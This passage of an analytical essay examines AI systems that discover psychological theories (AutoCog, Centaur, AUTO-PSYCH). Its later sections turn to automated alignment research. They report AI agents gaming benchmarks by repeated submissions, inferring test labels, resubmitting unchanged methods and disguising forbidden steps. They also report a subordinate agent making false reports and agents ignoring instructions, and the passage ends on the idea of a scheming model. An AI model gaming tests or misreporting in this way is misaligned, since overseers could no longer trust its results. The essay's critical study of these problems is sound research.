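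AI systems may still be good critics. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors and an AI judge mostly preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid experts. But a preferred review does not necessarily catch more errors. Li and colleagues found that raters gave higher marks to AI-written theories with more causal paths, although theories with more paths did not make better predictions.

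Human rivals bring different experience. The 2022 letter about face brightness, for example, came from specialists in visual perception, which was not the original study's field. Data from another source help even more, because they can contradict all the agents at once, even if none of them proposes boredom as an explanation. So it makes sense to let agents rehearse the dispute on simulated data, where each cycle takes few resources, and to reserve the human rivals' time for the final design and the new participants.

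### Who should speak for the rival theory

An advocate has to state the theory in its strongest form, commit to predictions, and concede when the evidence against it is strong enough. Li and colleagues' comparison suggests that language models are better at the first two than at conceding. The 73 researchers in the comparison included 13 senior scientists and 60 doctoral students. The task was to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the estimated share of women among its authors, are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. They scored the predictions from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance.

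| Prediction | Language models, average | Researchers, average |
|---|---|---|
| Single features, race | 0.416 | 0.411 |
| Single features, gender | 0.624 | 0.578 |
| Combinations of features, race | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| Combinations of features, gender | near 0 | near 0 |

The average model did at least as well as the average researcher, but pooling predictions helped the researchers more than the models because the researchers' errors differed from one another. For single features and race, the researchers' pooled predictions scored 0.584 and the models' scored 0.475. On the hardest task, combinations of features and gender, researchers who had published on inequality scored only 0.118, though this was significantly better than the other researchers.

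After everyone had seen the real patterns, the models rewrote their explanations more than the researchers did, by 42% on average. But how much a model changed its theory had no clear relation to how wrong its predictions had been, while the researchers changed theirs more after larger errors. This is a serious weakness in an advocate, because an observer can learn little about the evidence from an agent that concedes as readily after a small error as after a large one. A scientist whose reputation is invested in a theory concedes reluctantly, so others can learn something when it happens. These results come from one study of patterns in published papers, and agents with explicit instructions on when to concede might do better.

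McQueen and Müller propose a procedure for theoretical disputes in which the critic must first build the strongest version of the theory, supervised by someone who holds it, and only then develop objections. An AI agent could do the building by writing the rival theory as a program, deriving its predictions and searching for the experiment that best separates it from the discovered theory. A person who believes the rival theory would then correct the program and approve both it and the agreed interpretation of each possible result before anyone collects data. The developers of the discovered theory should speak for it themselves, since they have something to lose if it fails.

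Sometimes, as with boredom, the rival theory has no proponents in the literature. The best advocate might then be someone who runs online studies for a living and has seen how people behave in the last ten minutes of one. For the choices13k theory, it might have been one of the researchers who ran the CPC15 laboratory sessions.

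## Several checks applied to one system

Jagadish and colleagues built AutoCog, a closed-loop system that gives each of two rival theories an AI advocate and replaces the weaker theory after every round of experiments. They ran recovery tests on the system, compared one of its theories with data from an older study, and preregistered predictions from another theory. They later ran the system on simulated participants instead of people.

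All of these tests concern one kind of decision. A participant sees two fictitious products rated by the same few experts and picks the one they think is better. Each rating appears next to the expert's reliability, such as 95%, which is the probability that the expert's rating reflects the product's true quality. Participants get no feedback after a choice.

Psychologists already had three theories of how people do this. Suppose four experts are 90, 80, 70 and 60% reliable. The first recommends product A and the other three recommend product B. A person who uses *take-the-best* follows the most reliable expert who distinguishes between the products, and picks A. A person who uses *tallying* counts recommendations and picks B, three to one. A person who uses *weighted adding* adds up the reliabilities of the experts who recommend each product and picks B, 2.1 to 0.9.

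### The four-stage cycle

A researcher gives AutoCog the task, two starting theories, and limits on the experiments and theories it may propose. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, does the rest. Each theory has a description in words, a program that outputs the probability of each choice, and a range of allowed values for every parameter.

At the start of the cycle, each advocate proposes an experiment, choosing experts and product pairs on which its own theory should do better than the rival. It also proposes a metric, a number calculated from people's choices that should differ between the two theories. AutoCog simulates the experiment under both theories and accepts the proposal only if 25 participants should be enough to tell the theories apart. An advocate may try three experiments with four metrics each. If all of them fail, AutoCog uses the last one anyway.

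AutoCog then recruits 25 people online for each of the two experiments. Each person makes about 96 choices in six to eight minutes and earns $0.80. The response keys stay locked for the first 1.5 seconds of each choice, which prevents very fast responses but not inattention.

In the third stage, AutoCog simulates both theories on every experiment so far, and an AI arbiter compares the simulated metrics with the observed ones. The arbiter decides which theory to change and whether it needs a new program or a new idea. In the last stage, the language model writes up to ten revisions. AutoCog keeps a revision only if it brings the simulated metrics closer to the observed ones across all the experiments.

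AutoCog draws each simulated person's parameters at random from the allowed ranges instead of fitting them to people's choices, as most systems of this kind do. To beat other theories, a flexible theory must therefore do well on average across those ranges, not just at one setting.

But this makes the ranges part of the theory. In both theories that won AutoCog's experiments with people, each simulated person guesses on 0 to 50% of trials. The average is 25%, so the predicted share for a product cannot exceed 87.5%, however good the product is. This limit is like the fixed error rate in the choices13k theory, and a more attentive group of people could prove it wrong.

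### Recovery of known and unusual strategies

For the recovery test, Jagadish and colleagues simulated people who used one of the three known strategies and started AutoCog from the other two. They ran it five times per strategy, with five cycles per run. They then used the share of simulated people who chose B to compare the theories it found with the true strategy on 24 standard product pairs.

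| Theories compared with the true strategy | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting theories | 0.066 | 26 |
| Both final theories, averaged | 0.013 | 11 |
| Better of the two final theories | 0.0025 | 5 |
| The true strategy, simulated again | 0.0006 | 2 |

The researchers used the known answer to pick the better of the two theories, so 0.013 is a more realistic figure than the impressive 0.0025. They also call the better theories indistinguishable from the truth because the difference between 0.0025 and 0.0006 was not significant (*p* = 0.10). With so few runs, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence of no difference.

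Good predictions did not always come from the right mechanism. A language model rated how similar each final theory's decision rule was to the true theory's, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant a recognisable variant. The average rating was 0.70 without noise, 0.60 when coin flips replaced half the simulated answers, and 0.53 when they replaced three-quarters. The prediction errors at these two noise levels were 0.011 and 0.029, well below the starting theories' 0.066.

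The language model had certainly read about the three known strategies, so the researchers also tried six that no textbook would recommend.

| Hidden strategy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Alternate between A and B | 0.003 |
| Repeat the previous choice | 0.005 |
| Choose at random | 0.014 |
| Follow the least reliable expert who distinguishes the products | 0.065 |
| Follow only the least reliable expert, and guess if that expert rates both the same | 0.141 |
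| Choose what most of the three known strategies would reject | 0.214 |

The first three results are good, and the third is especially reassuring because there was no pattern to find and AutoCog didn't report one. On the fourth, it found the exact rule in at least two of three runs.

AutoCog did badly on the last two strategies, which the paper calls *single-cue* and *anti-majority*, with typical misses of 38 and 46 percentage points. For comparison, a theory that predicts an even split for every pair can never have an error above 0.25. Jagadish and colleagues write that AutoCog can find theories that behave like these strategies if it runs for 20 cycles instead of five, but the errors they report don't show this. If real people used a strategy this unusual, AutoCog might well return a more conventional theory that was wrong.

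Other tests suggest that recovery depends on well-chosen experiments. When AutoCog designed its own experiments, it recovered the repetition strategy in all three runs and the rule of following the least reliable distinguishing expert in two. With random experiments, it recovered neither in any run. But three runs per version is very few, and Prystawski and colleagues, who built AUTO-PSYCH, cite simulations in which random experiments sometimes led to better estimates than experiments chosen to separate theories.

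### Transfer to data from 2014

AutoCog's first series of experiments with people used ratings of 0 or 1 and started from take-the-best and weighted adding. AutoCog ran ten experiments with 250 participants over five cycles. The best theory's error on these experiments fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the last.

The winning theory is a *subjective-weighting* theory, in which people distort the experts' reliabilities before adding up the ratings:

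weight = reliability^*γ*

The exponent *γ* differs from person to person, and varying it lets one formula cover all three older theories. At *γ* = 0, every expert counts equally, which is tallying. At *γ* = 1, the theory is weighted adding. At *γ* = 10, the four experts in the earlier example get weights of about 0.349, 0.107, 0.028 and 0.006. The first outweighs the other three together, so the person picks A, as with take-the-best.

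Two earlier projects had reached an equivalent formula by other methods. This gives the formula some support, although Jagadish worked on both projects. Gemini is unlikely to have copied the earlier results, because they became public after its training data ended.

For the transfer test, Jagadish and colleagues used data from Hilbig and Moshagen's *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification* (2014), which proposed a method for identifying which strategy people use. The data cover 24 product pairs and four experts with reliabilities of 90, 80, 70 and 60%.

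| Theory | Mean squared error | Standard error | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective weighting | 0.0377 | 0.0047 | 19 |
| Weighted adding | 0.0537 | 0.0111 | 23 |
| Take-the-best | 0.0760 | 0.0288 | 28 |
| Tallying | 0.0784 | 0.0201 | 28 |

The new theory, subjective weighting, did best, but it beat weighted adding by only 0.016. Two of the 24 pairs could produce that lead on their own, if weighted adding missed both by 44 points and subjective weighting got both exactly right. The standard errors are also large enough that the lead could be due to chance. A test that compared the two theories pair by pair could be more precise, but the researchers don't report one.

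The error was also almost four times as large as on AutoCog's own experiments. The theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's choices, so it mostly ordered the pairs correctly but misjudged how strong the preferences were. The built-in guessing could be one reason, if people in the older study chose more consistently.

The test used different people but largely the same task. AutoCog's task was adapted from this study, and the study's 24 pairs were also used to score the recovery tests. The result is a reason to think the theory describes more than the 250 people recruited online. It provides little evidence about whether the theory holds for other reliabilities, more experts or a different kind of choice.

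### The preregistered test of diminishing returns

In a second series of ten experiments, the ratings could be any whole number from 0 up to a maximum, such as 5. AutoCog started from take-the-best and tallying, and had discarded both within two cycles. The winner was a theory of *diminishing returns*, in which an extra point matters more when the rating is low. It replaces each rating *x* with a subjective value

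*u*(*x*) = (*x* + *s*)^*α* − *s*^*α*

and then adds up the values, weighted by the experts' reliabilities. At *α* = 1, an extra point always counts the same. Smaller values of *α* make the curve flatter towards the top, and *s* softens the steep part near zero. With *α* = 0.5 and *s* close to zero, *u* is roughly the square root.

Suppose four equally reliable experts give product A the ratings 1, 4, 2 and 2, and product B the ratings 0, 5, 2 and 2.

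| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1, 4, 2, 2 | 0, 5, 2, 2 |
| Sum of the ratings | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of their square roots | 5.83 | 5.06 |

The products tie on a linear scale. On a square-root scale, A scores higher because its advantage of 1 over 0 adds 1 point, while B's advantage of 5 over 4 adds 0.24.

Jagadish and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, the product pairs and the analysis code, then tested the hypotheses on 150 new participants. Fifty participants chose between products for which diminishing returns and an older theory predicted opposite choices. The other hundred saw pairs like the one above, and pairs that appeared once with low ratings and once with every rating raised by the same amount. For example, a pair rated 2, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 2, 1, 1 became 5, 3, 4, 4 and 3, 5, 4, 4. If returns diminish, the same differences should matter less when the ratings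 are higher.

| Hypothesis | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choices match diminishing returns more often than weighted adding | 63% against 37% | Lead of 11 to 42 points |
| 1. More often than tallying | 68% against 32% | Lead of 23 to 48 points |
| 1. More often than take-the-best | 63% against 37% | Lead of 13 to 40 points |
| 2. People choose an advantage low on the scale over an equal one high on the scale more than half the time | In 58.2% of these choices, on average | 54.3 to 62.1% |
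| 3. The preference for the favoured product weakens after the shift | From 77.4% to 74.5%, a drop of 0.029 | −0.003 to 0.061 |

The evidence for the first two hypotheses is clear. The third passed its preregistered test (*p* = 0.036), which was one-sided, counting only a drop as a success. A one-sided test was legitimate because the researchers chose the direction in advance. But the interval includes zero, and a two-sided test would have given a *p*-value of about 0.07.

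The drop is also small. Under the square-root rule, the two-point differences are worth 1.41 at the bottom of the scale and 0.50 after the shift. By the theory's own formula for turning values into choices, someone who follows this rule and picks the favoured product 77% of the time when the ratings are low should pick it only 61% of the time after the shift. The theory allows much gentler curves, and people who always choose the same way would show no drop, so the result doesn't refute it. But the test checked only the direction of the effect, and a theory in the form of a program could have predicted its size.

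A bigger problem is that the researchers left out a rival theory. The second series had ended in a tie between diminishing returns and a *threshold* theory, each with an error of 0.0180. In the threshold theory, people treat each rating as good enough or not, then add up the reliabilities of the experts whose ratings are good enough. Jagadish and colleagues chose diminishing returns after looking at plots of the predictions. The threshold theory had predicted a nearly even split for 72 of 134 product pairs, compared with 27 for diminishing returns.

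That was a reasonable choice, but the researchers made it after seeing the data. The comparison may also have been unfair because of how the threshold theory was coded. The program gives each simulated person a random threshold between 0 and 10. If the highest possible rating is 5, half of these people find nothing good enough and guess, which pushes the predictions towards an even split. The theory's description doesn't require this.

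With lower thresholds, the theory can explain much of what the preregistered study found. Someone who accepts any rating above zero will prefer product A in the example, because only B has a zero. Once every rating is three points higher, that person accepts them all and has no preference. So in examples like these, a minority who avoid zeros could produce the results for both the second and third hypotheses. Comparing a step from 1 to 2 with a step from 4 to 5 would show whether zeros are the reason.

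Jagadish and colleagues describe the finding as a new fact about how people decide, and note that it echoes prospect theory. Diminishing sensitivity is one of the best-known ideas in the field, so a language model would readily propose it. That makes it less surprising that the search ended there, but it doesn't weaken the preregistered result, since the participants could have chosen otherwise.

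### Running AutoCog on simulated participants

Recruiting people is the slow and expensive part of the cycle. In September, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues replaced human participants with Centaur, a language model that imitates people in psychology experiments (*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, 2026). Its developers further trained an existing model, Llama 3.1, on more than ten million decisions from 160 experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Several of AutoCog's makers had helped build Centaur.

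They ran AutoCog once, for 25 cycles and 50 experiments, with ratings on a scale as in the second series. The run took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor. They then tested the two final theories on the second series' ten experiments with people, which this run had not used.

| Theory | Source | Error on the ten human experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | These ten experiments | 0.018 |
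| Threshold | These ten experiments | 0.018 |
| Early stopping | Centaur | 0.021 |
| Relative advantage | Centaur | 0.034 |
| Take-the-best | Starting theory | 0.110 |
| Tallying | Starting theory | 0.161 |

In the *early-stopping* theory, people consult the experts in order of reliability and may stop at any of them. They are more likely to stop when the difference between the products is large relative to the largest difference on display. If they never stop, they use a weighted sum. In the *relative-advantage* theory, a very large difference from one expert overshadows small differences from the others.

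The 0.021 is a strong result because the two theories at 0.018 had an advantage. AutoCog had developed them on these same ten experiments, so their scores measure fit rather than transfer. The comparison with the starting theories is less impressive because both ignore the size of a difference, and the researchers give no figure for weighted adding, which takes size into account.

### What Centaur's critics found

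Simulated participants can create artifacts of their own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain how a model can predict people well and still be a bad stand-in for them. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine is better for 50 rounds, then the second is. The person switches once, after round 55. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices that follow the first one. But if the model plays by itself, with its own past choices as input, it never switches.

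Centaur had a similar problem. When it played a game like this by itself, it switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training predicted less accurately but switched more convincingly. Centaur also made far more errors than people do on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning.

The results conflict on a third task, where people explore more if they have more choices left. *Centaur* (2024), which introduced the model, reported that the model's simulated choices matched the variety of human behaviour on this task. Namazova and colleagues found that the model did not explore more when it had more choices left. One of the critics, Strittmatter, also helped to build AutoCog.

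*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of the model's success to patterns in the sequence of people's choices. Centaur still beat specialised theories when the researchers removed the task description, but did worse than those theories on some tasks when they removed the earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". A model that followed this order would no longer have matched the participants' choices, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised theories on all four tasks tested. It did better with the original instructions, so the text had some effect on its predictions.

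*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the Centaur model has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves very implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. It adds that even a model that behaved like people would not explain why people behave that way.

### Why Centaur may have been good enough here

The AutoCog paper accepts that Centaur is imperfect, but argues that a discovery system needs less from a simulator than a researcher who wants exact numbers does. The system uses the simulated choices only to judge which of two theories is better and whether a revision is an improvement. If theory X matches both people's and Centaur's choices better than theory Y does, it doesn't matter much that Centaur gets the exact share of each choice wrong.

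They also give three reasons why this task suited Centaur. Its training data included the version of the task with ratings of 0 or 1, and the new version differed only slightly. Participants never learn whether they chose correctly, so Centaur could not exploit the right answers. Each choice is independent of earlier ones, so the task avoids the sequences where critics had found the worst problems.

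These reasons are plausible, but they also limit the result. Centaur worked on a task similar to one for which human data already existed. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's errors could lead AutoCog to a theory of Centaur instead of a theory of people, and that the arbiter could not detect this. They recommend switching to human participants once the rival theories make similar predictions or the experiments stray far from Centaur's training data.

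The published code shows that both theories from the Centaur run omit diminishing returns, the effect that the preregistered study had found in people. The theories use only the differences between the two products' ratings, so 1 against 0 counts the same as 5 against 4. A theory can score 0.021 on average despite this omission, evidently because the ten experiments contained too few choices that depended on diminishing returns, or too much noise, for the average to reveal it.

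Testing simulators on known effects before using them for discovery would help. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) takes this approach, using 45 hypotheses from 12 studies of people. Such a test shows whether the simulated participants reproduce the effects that interest psychologists, which a model can fail to do even if it predicts most individual choices.

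### Comparison with AUTO-PSYCH

The makers of AUTO-PSYCH, the other closed-loop system that recruits people online, checked different things.

| | AutoCog | AUTO-PSYCH |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One, in two versions | Three |
| Searches per task or version, using human data | One | Three |
| Parameters | Drawn from fixed ranges | Fitted to the data |
| Preregistered follow-up | 150 people, one theory | 1,108 people, three theories |
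| Transfer test on another source | One study from 2014 | None |

Running the search three times matters because each run can produce a different theory. In AUTO-PSYCH's language task, people see a few pictures and a one-word clue, such as "glasses", and guess which picture the speaker means. The three searches on this task produced three different theories, and only two of them clearly beat the best older theory in the follow-up. AutoCog searched only once on each version of its task, so nobody knows whether a second search would have led to diminishing returns again.

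The follow-up also shows how much the choice of questions affects a comparison. Prystawski and colleagues chose half of the displays because the theories disagreed about them, and the other half at random. The best theory's lead over the older one was more than twice as large on the first half as on the random half. The theory that failed to stand out did slightly better than the older one on the first half and slightly worse on the random half, though neither difference was clear.

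AutoCog's first preregistered hypothesis was tested only on product pairs for which the theories predicted opposite choices. That is a good way to find out which theory is right, but it doesn't show how much better the theory of diminishing returns would predict ordinary choices. If half the pairs had been chosen at random instead, the test would have shown both.

AUTO-PSYCH did well on its own recovery tests, including some with deliberately strange rules. One simulated group judged a series of coin flips as more random the more heads it contained. The system recovered these strange rules even better than it recovered theories from the literature. AutoCog seemed to do worse on its hardest strategies, but going against the majority of three other strategies is a much more complex rule than preferring heads.

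The AUTO-PSYCH paper also tested its winning theories by removing one mechanism at a time. In the language task, the first five removals made almost no difference to the predictions. One of the removed mechanisms distinguished colour pictures from black-and-white ones, although the experiment had no black-and-white pictures. Much of the remaining complexity did improve the predictions. Jagadish and colleagues tested AutoCog with different components replaced, but did not remove mechanisms from its winning theories. The early-stopping theory, which has six adjustable parameters, would be a good candidate for this test.

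### What remains unchecked

The team that built AutoCog ran all the tests of its theories. The data and code are public, so others could repeat the analysis or start a new search with a different language model. They would need the code to find out which starting theories belong to which series of human experiments, because the paper contradicts itself on this. An independent group could also test people in a supervised laboratory, which would show whether the built-in guessing rate describes people in general or only online participants paid $0.80.

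The two winning theories are also inconsistent with each other. In subjective weighting, people distort the experts' reliabilities, while in diminishing returns they use the reliabilities as given. If all the ratings are 0 or 1, diminishing returns predicts the same choices as ordinary weighted adding, except for how consistently people follow the rule. But weighted adding was one of the theories that subjective weighting replaced in the first series. A combined theory that distorts both ratings and reliabilities might work better, but it would need its own preregistered test. No theory from AutoCog has passed both a transfer test on older data and a preregistered test.

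No one has shown that either theory applies outside this task. AutoCog's participants had all the information in front of them and lost nothing if they chose badly. Real shoppers rarely see a percentage beside each reviewer's name, so they have to learn whom to trust, often from their own bad purchases, and they may stop reading after two reviews. The system might also work less well on tasks where choices depend on one another, because there would be many more possible experiments and theories.

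Finally, AutoCog checks that a program runs and predicts the data, but not that it matches its description, as Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge. In the Centaur run, for example, the programs for the early-stopping and relative-advantage theories both pull the experts' reliabilities towards equality before using them, by an amount that varies from person to person and averages half the distance. Neither description mentions this, so a psychologist who read only the descriptions would not know that the theories' success may depend on people treating experts as more similar in reliability than they are.

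One way to check the description is to have someone write a new program from it alone and compare the two programs' predictions. If the predictions differ, the evidence supports the original program, and the description needs correcting before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

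## Relying on automated alignment research

AutoCog's theories are about people, who will probably choose between products in much the same way next year. *Alignment research* studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, and those systems change every few months as developers release new models. AI systems now do some of this research, so developers have to decide whether to trust one system's finding about how to make the next one safe.

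Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also covers all AI research and development, so it doesn't show Claude's share of alignment research. METR, an outside evaluator with access to confidential evidence, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

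### Training a strong model with a weaker one's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a smaller version of this problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one and gets some of the labels wrong. The aim is to train the strong model to do nearly as well as it would have with correct labels.

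Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents' score was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's labels, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training with correct labels. If *w* were 60% and *c* were 80%, *s* would be 64.6% at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at a PGR of 0.97.

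Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both subjects. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse there.

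Wen and colleagues also took a method with a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that they were at fault, since they had tried only one way of extracting the model's preferences. One method carried over to two new datasets, but the study does not show that any of the methods works on a production model.

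The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. In programming, they grouped solutions by the language model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. Neither trick uses the weak model's labels, so researchers can't learn from them how to supervise a stronger model.

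Testing on harder or differently sourced problems would normally expose such shortcuts, but it didn't here because the same patterns held in the new problems. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which turned the test data into validation data. Some kept the random starting point that scored best, and some worked out individual test labels from changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets, as they did with the two methods.

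### The CRUX shadow evaluations

Weak-to-strong supervision gives agents a score to improve. In most research, someone first has to decide what evidence would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of the CRUX project.

Their method is the *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

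Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One, co-written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's input data have drifted from its training data. For each paper's question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access.

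The researchers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the data-drift paper 1 ("strong reject"). The agent that wrote the data-drift paper had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

The agents' engineering was much better. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but they failed in five other ways.

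| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what deserves publication | Dropped reasonable hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
| Ineffective backtracking | Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards |
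| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and in one case stopped seven hours early |
| Instruction drift | Ignored rules on how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be |

Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts raised later. This is limited evidence that AI can help check research, because both papers were bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

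They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. Five times, a subordinate agent reported something false, and the main agent caught it each time.

A repeat of the data-drift project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures, so those failures were not specific to one model or its software. The sample is still tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. Newer models may do better.

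Experts easily saw that these papers were bad. This is reassuring about current agents, but it is weak evidence about whether experts would notice an error in a convincing paper.

### A training method that reduces deception

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports findings that a developer might want to use. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. One was deception, which the researchers define as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false. The model in this case was Google's Gemma-2-2B, and each method could train it for about half an hour.

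For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best of 163 methods for deception closed 82% of the gap.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

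To rely on the method elsewhere, a developer needs to know why the score rose. The training may have made the model less willing to lie (the *honesty theory*), or it may have taught the model to recognise the situations in deception benchmarks and behave well in those (the *test-recognition theory*). Both theories predict a higher score, much as interference and boredom both predicted falling accuracy.

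This system is easier to audit than most discovery systems. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text so that nobody could change it after seeing the results. One AI monitor checked the code for benchmark data and for material copied from stronger models. Another checked that the code matched the description, a check that AutoCog does not do.

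Afterwards, the researchers had AI systems search the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating. They confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods reported as best was among these cases. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is.

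But Claude Opus 4.8 invented the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so a kind of cheating that it fails to classify as such could have passed all three stages. The 2.4% is therefore a minimum. If the search caught 60% of cases, for example, there were about 65 in total. Planting known cases in the records would show how many the search misses.

Researchers could use a recovery test to check the benchmark itself. They could train some models to be honest and others only to recognise benchmark questions, then see whether the deception score differs between the two groups. If both groups score well, the 82% is no evidence for the honesty theory.

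Such a test can only include faults that researchers know how to build. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, add that somebody must also judge how much an experiment on a purpose-built model reveals about a real one. The experiment's results cannot settle that question. A memory researcher can recruit more people to test a theory, but a developer cannot release a dangerous model to find out whether the benchmark was right. Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

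### Models that do not exist yet

The method for deception transferred to a benchmark that the agents had never seen and to Gemma-2-9B, a model 4.5 times as large. It also did well in Petri, an automated audit that holds open-ended conversations with a model to provoke misbehaviour. Developing the method on several benchmarks mattered, because methods developed on only one did not generalise.

Gemma-2-9B belongs to the same family as the original model, though, so it may share the property that made the method work. For four of the other problems, the researchers tested on a different model family. For example, a method that reduced power-seeking in a Llama model also worked on a Phi model 4.7 times as large. A test on another family would be easy to add for deception.

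The next model matters most, but nobody can sample it. The forecast intervals of Andrews and colleagues apply only if a new source comes about in the same way as the old ones, and a more capable successor does not. It may be better at telling a test from ordinary use, which is where the honesty and test-recognition theories differ. Sampling ten more small models would narrow the interval, but the interval still would not apply to the successor.

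In one experiment that comes closer to the real problem, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

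This is a better result than the half point on Sonnet 4.0, and the researchers rejected any data that made the model more aware of being evaluated. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score, so the 65% doesn't come from an independent test. The 65% is also the best result from more than 50 attempts. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a production model may well go through.

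Both models in this experiment also came from Anthropic. If their training gave them the same mistaken idea of an honest answer, Sonnet 5 could write examples that teach the mistake, and Opus 4.8 could learn it without either model showing signs of a problem. A psychologist can also share a bias with participants, but they did not all learn to think from the same text and under the same company's training methods.

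Preregistering a test on the next model would prevent researchers from adjusting the method to suit that model. The short papers that the agents froze specify the method but deliberately leave out results. A preregistration would have to add a prediction, for instance that the method will at least halve the rate of deception. Once the next model exists, the developers could train two copies from the same early version, one with the method and one without, and compare them before release.

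One successful prediction would still be only one case, and any fault in the benchmark would affect it too. If the next model recognises the benchmark better than its predecessors did, the prediction may come true for the wrong reason. A public plan could also end up in the next model's training data and expose the model to details of its own test. Developers could avoid this by keeping the test questions private and publishing only a digital fingerprint of the file.

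A rival team should therefore write the decisive test. Someone who believes the test-recognition theory could design long, ordinary-looking tasks in which lying would help the model finish. Both teams would agree in advance how much deception would count against the honesty theory. Outsiders can already do this for Gemma, because Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks. AI agents could help write the tasks, but agents with the same blind spots may all write tasks that a trained model recognises as tests.

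The rival team needs the company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, and others may be unable to check the team's conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers build AI faster. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

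### When an error is deliberate

An AI system that studies AI might gain from a wrong answer, unlike the discovery systems in the preceding cases. If it is *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, it could favour methods that leave that objective intact.

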